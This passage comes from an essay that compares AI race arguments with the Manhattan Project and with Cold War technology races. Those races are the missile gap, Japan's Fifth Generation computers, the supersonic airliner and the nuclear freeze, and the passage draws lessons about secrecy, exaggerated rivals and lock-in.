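Matthew Rendall, who co-wrote the paper on the triple risk of an AI race, looks for a deeper reason in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026). Macrosecuritisation means presenting an issue as a threat to the survival of all humanity rather than of one country. Many scientists and some politicians presented the bomb this way in 1945, and a few called for world government. But Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it, Rendall writes in a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*.

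Rendall sees this as a case of the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people disagree about whether it is dangerous. By the time they agree, armies, industries and alliances have formed around it, and it is hard to get rid of.

He also argues that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer, but would make a war much worse if deterrence ever failed. For example, if the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, a president in office for four years would face a risk of about 4%, while the risk over a century would be about 63%. Each generation gets most of the benefit and leaves much of the danger to later ones. In surveys, many Americans and Russians have said that a nuclear war could well kill them, yet few called it one of their country's biggest problems. They see it as a distant danger that they can do nothing about.

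Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that nuclear weapons persist because having them has become part of how nuclear powers see themselves, so disarming would threaten their identity. This may help explain why those states keep their weapons now. Rendall's account of early disagreement fits 1946 better, because the United States had then been a nuclear power for less than a year. But if Stalin never took international control seriously, agreement in Washington would not have been enough.

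AI could follow the same path if the chance of disaster from each new model looks small. Rendall borrows an image from the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of companies climbing a ladder in the dark. They earn five times as much on each rung, but if anyone reaches the top rung, the ladder explodes and kills everybody. Rendall and colleagues add that apparent success in controlling AI could make governments complacent, as decades without a nuclear war have done. The position is better than in 1946 in one respect, because Xi and Trump have both agreed to discuss the dangers, though neither has accepted a limit.

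### How the phrase spread, and what its users forget

People rarely called for "a new Manhattan Project" during the Cold War. Wellerstein searched American books for that phrase and "a Manhattan Project for" and found that both became more common only after the Soviet Union fell. By 2013 he was seeing a new call almost every week. People wanted a Manhattan Project for cancer, solar power, nutritional supplements and, in one case, protecting Manhattan from the sea. *Narrative and nuclear weapons politics* describes the Manhattan Project story as a creation myth that has come to stand for big science and collective effort in general.

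Wellerstein thinks people who use the phrase forget about secrecy, which affected everything the project did. Nobody could have called for the original project in public, because its security officers would have silenced them. Bush told Roosevelt in 1942 that defending the budget before a congressional committee would ruin the secrecy. Roosevelt paid for the early work from special funds, and officials turned away members of Congress who asked questions, including Senator Harry Truman. Bush had estimated that the expanded programme would cost $400 million, but it ended up costing about $2 billion.

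The secrecy was mainly meant to keep the Germans from learning about the bomb, as Wellerstein's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013) explains. But the Soviet Union, an ally, had the best spies. A summary of the British report on the bomb reached Moscow in September 1941, around the time American scientists learned of its findings. Soviet officials even took the secrecy as a clue, because the names of leading American physicists had disappeared from scientific journals.

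Unlike most people who invoke the Manhattan Project, Aschenbrenner discusses secrecy. He wants less secrecy towards Congress and more protection against spies. The project's history suggests that keeping spies out will be difficult. Ord guesses that even a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within two months to two years. Rivals would then be close behind, so researchers could not count on a lead to give them time for safety work at the end. Ord acknowledges that Soviet spying benefited from unusual conditions, such as the many communist sympathisers at British universities. But AI companies have so far been less secure than Los Alamos, and the American lead is already short.

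### Five differences and one likeness

Martin and Halina wrote their comparison around 2019, when governments were announcing their first AI strategies. Some of the differences they identified have held up better than others.

| The Manhattan Project | AI in about 2019 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists understood the basic science before it began | Nobody understood the principles of intelligence | There is still no agreed theory, but AI has improved rapidly without one |
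| The goal was clear, and a test explosion proved success | Researchers had no agreed test for AGI | They still have none |
| Leading experts worked together under military control | Experts worked for competing companies | They still do |
| One project got about $30 billion in today's money | No single project came close | Four companies plan to spend $650 billion this year, each on its own projects |
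| Fear of Nazi Germany made the work urgent | Concerns about AI were much milder | Many officials fear China, but the two countries are not at war |

The analogy fits spending better now than it did in 2019. Martin and Halina warned that a crash programme is a risky investment when nobody understands the science. But AI companies have found that they can get better models largely by building more infrastructure. The Manhattan Project also spent most of its budget on building. Only about 8% went to scientific work, while 60% went to the plants at Oak Ridge, most of which were for separating uranium.

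The lack of a clear goal is still a serious problem for anyone proposing a Manhattan Project for AGI. Everybody at the 1945 test could see that the bomb worked. A government building AGI might not be able to tell when to stop, or whether a rival had built it first. Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid, which many companies built piecemeal and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale.

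They accept one similarity, which is that the people who build a technology may have little say in how governments use it. So far this is less true of AI than it was of the bomb. AI researchers can publish warnings, talk to senators or resign and explain why, and a chief executive can delay a model. They would lose much of that freedom in a secret state project. Copying the Manhattan Project would therefore make AI more like the bomb in the way that the project's scientists most regretted.

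### Which parts of the analogy hold

The Manhattan Project is good evidence that a government can build a new technology very quickly once it decides to. Roosevelt's first uranium committee achieved little in three years. Over the next three years, the government spent more than 100 times as much and produced two kinds of bomb. The effort took about 0.4% of national income at its peak in 1944, and its total cost equalled nine days of American spending on the war. Money was therefore not the main obstacle, though a peacetime government would find it harder to move so many workers and scientists. The Genesis Mission invokes the Manhattan Project but started with little new money, so it doesn't show what the US government could do.

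The project's history also supports taking a rival seriously before the evidence is complete. In 1942 a German bomb was a reasonable fear, and waiting for proof could have been disastrous. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* adds that without the project the bomb would have come some years later, probably in several countries at about the same time. That is speculation, but it is a fair reply to the claim that the project only made the arms race start earlier.

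The history offers much less support for the idea that winning brings lasting safety. The United States easily beat Germany, which was hardly competing, but lost its monopoly four years later to the Soviet Union, which it had not been racing. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), some scholars find the nuclear age most useful for thinking about how a technology changes strategy between rivals, even though AI has far more uses than a bomb. For that purpose, the years after 1945 are a better guide than the Manhattan Project itself.

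Wellerstein would accept a new Manhattan Project only against a threat as grave as a Nazi bomb seemed to be. Somebody who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage may think China poses such a threat, and the history of the 1940s can't prove them wrong. But that history suggests two precautions. The US government should find out early what its rival is doing, which Groves did not start to do in earnest until late 1943. It should also decide beforehand what evidence would make it stop, because by the time Goudsmit learned that Germany had no bomb, the United States was already planning to use its own against Japan.

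## Other technology races in which the story was contested

Wartime secrecy kept most critics of the atomic bomb from arguing in public, but in peacetime Americans have often debated openly whether a rival was ahead and what to do about it. The race argument prevailed in debates over Soviet missiles and a Japanese computer project, but not over a supersonic airliner, which Congress stopped funding. In the early 1980s, a mass movement for a nuclear freeze challenged the argument with mixed results.

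### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik. Air Force generals warned that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy America's forces before they could strike back, and senators including Stuart Symington, Lyndon Johnson and John Kennedy repeated the warning. A *National Intelligence Estimate*, which the US State Department later published, treated as crucial the question of whether the Soviets could gain enough of a lead in 1961 to "impose their will".

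Analysts had little evidence. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a CIA history, describes how they relied on test flights, a limited number of U-2 spy plane photographs, and Soviet boasts. When Nikita Khrushchev said in February 1959 that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs, CIA staff accepted it as fact. Early in 1960 the intelligence agencies agreed on a forecast of Soviet ICBM numbers, except that the Air Force expected higher numbers in the later years. Analysts worked out the true numbers afterwards.

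| Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual | Agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

President Eisenhower's own officials disputed the missile gap. A panel of missile experts had expected 20 to 30 Soviet tests between November 1958 and July 1959. By August there had been only 15, so the panel concluded that Moscow was not running a crash programme. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that there was no gap. But he explained that analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. To suspicious senators, this sounded as if the administration had changed its method to get a better answer.

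Analysts then looked for the missiles, but by April 1960 they had checked about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. With American contractors' help, they estimated that a force of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could see any sign of such an effort. The Air Force replied that the analysts were missing the evidence. This was hard to disprove because U-2 flights had not covered large areas of the Soviet Union, and on 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two of the suspected sites.

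Satellites broke the deadlock. In August 1960 the secret Corona programme brought back the first usable satellite photographs of the Soviet Union. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, said in the spring of 1961 that the gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev wanted to seem stronger than he was. After better photographs that summer, the agencies cut their estimate in September to between 10 and 25 launchers. In its dissent in the US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), the Air Force still thought that about 50 had been likely in mid-1961. The Soviets had built so few because their first ICBM was huge and could not stay fuelled for long, and they were waiting for a better one. American analysts had seen them test the first model repeatedly and assumed that they would deploy it widely.

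The correction came too late to stop the American build-up. Eisenhower had already started the main missile programmes, and Kennedy had campaigned on the gap in 1960. According to Military Wiki, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in February 1961 that there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort. But in March Kennedy asked Congress to speed up the Polaris missile submarines and double Minuteman missile production capacity. The agencies did not agree on the lower figure for another six months, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen.

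McNamara admitted in a 1967 speech that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He said that in 1961 the Soviets had few missiles but could have built many more, so the administration built up its own arsenal in case they did. The photographs had disproved the claim that the Soviets were ahead, but they could not show what the Soviets would do next. Officials who wanted more missiles could therefore stop claiming there was a missile gap and still argue for the buildup.

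Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the AI race to the nuclear competition of these years and calls for a new détente based on AI arms control. But the arms agreements of the 1970s relied on satellites that let each superpower count the other's missiles, and, as Rendall and colleagues observe, nobody can count AI in that way.

### Who gains from an exaggerated rival

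The political scientist Jack Snyder offered a general explanation for such errors in *Myths of Empire* (1991), a study of why great powers overreach. The benefits of an aggressive foreign policy go to a few groups, such as armed services and arms makers, while taxpayers share the cost. Those groups therefore have a strong reason to organise, and they often control the information others need to judge their claims. They exaggerate foreign threats to win support, and trade favours so that each gets the programme it wants. The resulting policy can be more aggressive than any one group would have chosen. Some of them, or their successors, may eventually believe the exaggerations. Snyder expected democracies to do better on the whole, because taxpayers can vote and open debate exposes false claims.

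The missile gap fits part of this argument well. In a US intelligence estimate from August 1960, the Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, forecast 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. The director of the CIA forecast 400, and the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, forecast 200. Parkinson and Potter write that the estimate's 36 dissenting footnotes supported the short-term interests of the individual services.

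But even the Army and Navy, which had no interest in flattering the Air Force, guessed more than twice the true number. Self-interest therefore explains the differences between the forecasts better than it explains why they were all too high. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) blames "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that a rival will do what you would do. For example, Americans relied on long-range bombers, so in 1955 analysts forecast that the Soviets would have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960, but that fleet never appeared either. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) attributes the crisis to the shock of Soviet progress in missiles and space, and says the official estimates contributed to it but did not cause it. The CIA had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Sputnik did alarm people who never saw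 a secret estimate.

Snyder's argument also suggests a remedy, which is to let groups with opposing interests see the same secrets. The Army and Navy had a reason to challenge the Air Force and enough access to do it. Rendall and colleagues cite Snyder in criticizing lobbying by the AI industry, where outsiders have much less access.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that could reason with knowledge. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading American AI researcher, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan was about to dominate a technology that Americans had invented. The warning sounded plausible because Japan had already overtaken the United States in memory chips and was winning car buyers. Roland (2002) reports in *Strategic Computing* that other computer scientists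 mocked Feigenbaum as "chicken little", but Congress believed him. He had long received money from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), and he recommended it as one of the institutions that could meet the challenge.

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued against panic in Reason's *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983). He had visited the Japanese institute and found about 40 engineers under 35, borrowed from computer companies for three years. He expected them to succeed in building new kinds of parallel computer, which was ordinary engineering. He thought giving machines common sense would take scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule, and when he asked who was working on that problem, he was told that no one was. He objected to talk of "a battle to the death" that only one country's computer industry could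 survive. He also warned against copying the Apollo moon programme, which could cut everything outside its plan because it did not depend on new science.

DARPA's leaders privately agreed with much of this. Its director, Robert Cooper, and its head of computing, Robert Kahn, visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong technical path. They used the threat anyway because they already wanted a large new computing programme. Kahn thought the technology was ripe, and Cooper wanted to move research from universities into industry. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted, adding that he had visited Japan specifically to collect material for the argument. When DARPA asked for $50 million to start, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee thought it should spend substantially more.

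Congress approved the Strategic Computing Initiative in December 1983, and DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on it over the following decade. American companies had meanwhile formed their own research consortium. *Project START* lists Britain's Alvey programme and Europe's ESPRIT among the other responses to Japan.

Critics had little effect on the decision. Two eminent computing experts, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, doubted that AI was ready for the military uses DARPA had promised, but their dissent appeared in a Pentagon advisory report a year after Congress had voted. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group worried about nuclear war, accused DARPA of building "killer robots". The accusation seems to have backfired. It made the programme more appealing to officers who wanted better weapons, and Roland writes that the group's opposition made the programme more credible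 in the Pentagon.

There is strong evidence that the race story helped DARPA get funding for its goals, though it did not set those goals. Roland judges that the argument about Japan did more than any other to sell the programme in Congress, and the officials who used it later said so. Reagan's rising defence budgets and DARPA's good reputation also helped, so a smaller programme might well have passed without the argument about Japan.

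Neither country built the thinking machines it wanted. According to a news report preserved by San José State University, the Japanese project fizzled out after ten years and $400 million, and the government offered to give the software away, even to foreigners. The Strategic Computing Initiative never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, but Roland credits it with some remarkable technical successes, and its managers carried the stronger parts into a new programme for high-performance computing. The best defence of a race story that turns out to be wrong is that it can still lead to useful work. A paper from the time, published by the Nautilus Institute (2012), suggested that the Japanese "may have done a great service" by drawing attention to the need for faster progress. This defence works only if the money does more good than it would have done elsewhere, and Brooks had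 feared that the spending would waste "a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems they could not yet solve.

### The supersonic airliner

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound, and the Soviet Union was working on its own, the Tu-144. In June 1963, a day after Pan American World Airways announced that it would take options on Concorde, President Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic transport (SST). Supporters argued that America would otherwise lose its dominance of civil aviation. The rivalry was real, and there was some demand for the American plane. Airlines ordered 122 of them, according to HistoryLink, but Boeing's first design was too heavy and costs rose.

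Opponents had several arguments, and historians disagree about which one mattered most. Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, argues that it was the sonic boom, the loud noise caused by a supersonic plane's shock wave. People could hear this problem for themselves. In 1964 the government tested more than 1,200 booms over Oklahoma City, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. By 1970 scientists were also warning that a large fleet might damage the ozone layer, although the evidence was still very uncertain. Senator William Proxmire, who led the opposition, attacked the project as a waste of public money.

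Objections to the supersonic plane's noise and cost were hard to separate, because noise made the economics worse. In 1959 the head of Continental Airlines estimated that a supersonic plane would cost two and a half times as much as an ordinary jet and do more than three times the work, according to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*. Suppose it did exactly three times the work at supersonic speed, but only as much as an ordinary jet when it had to slow down over land. It would then have to fly supersonic for at least three quarters of its flying hours to justify its price, even if fuel cost nothing extra. By 1970 the government was proposing to ban civilian supersonic flight over land, which would have ruled out the busy routes across the United States. Opponents of the sonic booms had therefore helped to shrink the plane's market, which strengthened the case of people who objected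 only to the cost.

In December 1970 the Senate voted to cut off the project's funding, but a compromise kept it going until March. Both houses then voted to end it. The Senate vote was 51 to 46, according to Gizmodo, so three senators changing sides would have reversed it. Objections about cost, noise and the environment could each have been decisive, since without any one of them opponents might have lost three votes. Personal politics mattered too. Time's *How the SST Died* describes President Nixon telephoning John Sherman Cooper, a Republican who had voted against the plane the year before but did not want to lose his influence with Nixon over foreign affairs.

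The best-supported conclusion is that the economic and environmental arguments won in combination. A newspaper article from that month, archived by Papers Past, remarked that economists and ecologists had for once found common cause. Roland similarly judges that supporters could not present the plane as either economically or environmentally harmless. Opponents argued that winning the race was not worthwhile, so they did not need to prove that Concorde was imaginary or that America would win some other way.

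They were largely right about the money. The Europeans built only 20 Concordes and the Soviets 17 Tu-144s, according to Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs*, and both programs needed huge subsidies. American Heritage concludes that losing the race saved the United States from a commercial disaster. Giving up was also easier because Boeing had the 747, which could carry many more people more cheaply. However, losing an airliner race meant losing sales and jobs, a risk senators could accept far more easily than falling behind in nuclear weapons.

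### The nuclear freeze

By 1980 many American conservatives believed that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in nuclear weapons and might soon be able to destroy most American land-based missiles in a surprise attack. Ronald Reagan called this a "window of vulnerability" and won the presidency promising to close it. The Soviets had built many large and accurate missiles, so this claim had a better basis than the claim of a missile gap. But the United States also had bombers and submarines that could retaliate. A commission appointed by Reagan made this point in April 1983, when it recommended judging the three forces together.

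As an alternative, the defence researcher Randall Forsberg had proposed in 1980 that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The freeze would be mutual and each country would check on the other, so Americans would not have to trust the Soviets or disarm first. The proposal also avoided the argument about who was ahead, because both countries could already destroy each other. In June 1982 as many as a million people rallied for it in New York, and that year voters approved it in most of the states that held referendums. In polls, about seven in ten Americans supported a freeze, but support fell sharply when pollsters asked about one that would leave the Soviets ahead or let them cheat.

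Reagan used those doubts to argue that a freeze would preserve a Soviet advantage and remove Moscow's reason to negotiate. He called the freeze "merely the illusion of peace" and suggested that foreign agents were behind some of the protests. The FBI found that the Soviets had tried to influence the movement but did not control it.

In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by two votes. In May 1983 it passed one by 278 to 149, but only after accepting an amendment that would cancel the freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time. The resolution was not binding, and the Senate rejected its own version that October. Three weeks after voting for the freeze, the House released money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. Many members evidently saw the resolution as an easy way to please voters. The public liked the idea of a freeze, but too few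 people based their vote on it to keep Walter Mondale, who supported one, from losing 49 states in the 1984 presidential election.

Yet Reagan did move towards arms control. He opened talks on long-range weapons in June 1982, softened his tone towards Moscow in January 1984, and signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles in December 1987. Scholars disagree about why. In *Confronting the Bomb* (2009), the historian Lawrence Wittner credits the peace movement. He cites Reagan's former national security adviser Robert McFarlane, who recalled that the White House saw the freeze as a threat to its missile funding and to Reagan's re-election. Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) stresses the autumn of 1983, when Reagan watched a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and learned that a NATO exercise may have made Soviet leaders fear a real attack. Others point to Reagan's lifelong dislike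 of nuclear weapons, to the pressure of his military build-up on the Soviet economy, or to Mikhail Gorbachev.

Gorbachev took power in March 1985, so he cannot explain the talks of 1982 or the speech of January 1984. The freeze movement had faded by 1987, so it cannot by itself explain the treaty, which also needed a Soviet leader willing to accept inspections and give up more missiles than the Americans did. There is fairly good evidence that the movement hastened the talks, because officials remembered worrying about it and the talks began when it was strongest, but only weak evidence that it caused the treaty.

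In 1983 the CIA told Congress that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since 1976. The race had been slower than it looked, which weakened the claim that the Soviets were pulling away, although their existing arsenal was no less dangerous.

### Comparing the four

| Case | Could outsiders check the race claim? | Counter-story | Decision | What people learned later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap | Hardly, because the evidence was secret | There is no crash programme | A large build-up | The Soviets had four launchers in mid-1961 |
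| Fifth Generation | Yes, by visiting Japan | Discoveries cannot be scheduled | $1 billion for computing | Neither project produced thinking machines |
| Supersonic airliner | Yes, from costs, orders and noise | The prize is not worth having | Congress ended funding | The rivals lost money |
| Nuclear freeze | In part | Both countries have enough, so both should stop | A non-binding vote, then talks | Soviet purchases had levelled off |

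Open information seems to have helped the critics of the airliner, as Snyder would expect. It did not help McCarthy, who published an accurate account of the Japanese project while Congress was still deciding. The difference may be that sonic booms would have disturbed millions of people, whereas few voters would notice a billion dollars spread over ten years of computer research.

The most successful counter-stories also mostly didn't dispute the rival's strength. Opponents of the airliner could admit that Concorde existed, and supporters of the freeze could admit that the Soviets were dangerous. Eisenhower's officials had to show that the supposed Soviet missiles did not exist, which was much harder even though they were right. This fits the research on competing frames, in which an argument's strength matters more than how often it is repeated, but other differences could explain it. For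 example, the airliner was not a weapon, and the freeze movement had a mass following that Eisenhower's officials lacked.

Four hand-picked cases can suggest how a race story wins or loses, but not how often. If Americans had argued over 40 technology races since 1945, someone could pick two victories and two defeats whether the race story had won 36 times or only four. Famous cases are also a biased sample, because people are more likely to retell an exaggeration that was exposed than a warning that proved correct.

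Scholars who have looked at longer periods disagree about whether Americans tend to exaggerate foreign threats. Mueller (2005), in *Simplicity and Spook*, finds that they have commonly done so since 1945. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* agrees, and argues that American leaders exaggerate threats to win support for ambitious foreign policies, which Cato generally opposes. But Wohlstetter (1974), a leading nuclear strategist who favoured strong defences, showed that after the missile gap American analysts underestimated how many missiles and bombers the Soviets would deploy. These underestimates continued for far longer than the gap, which lasted about three years. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States. An official who had learned from the missile gap to discount every warning would have been repeatedly wrong in the late 1960s.
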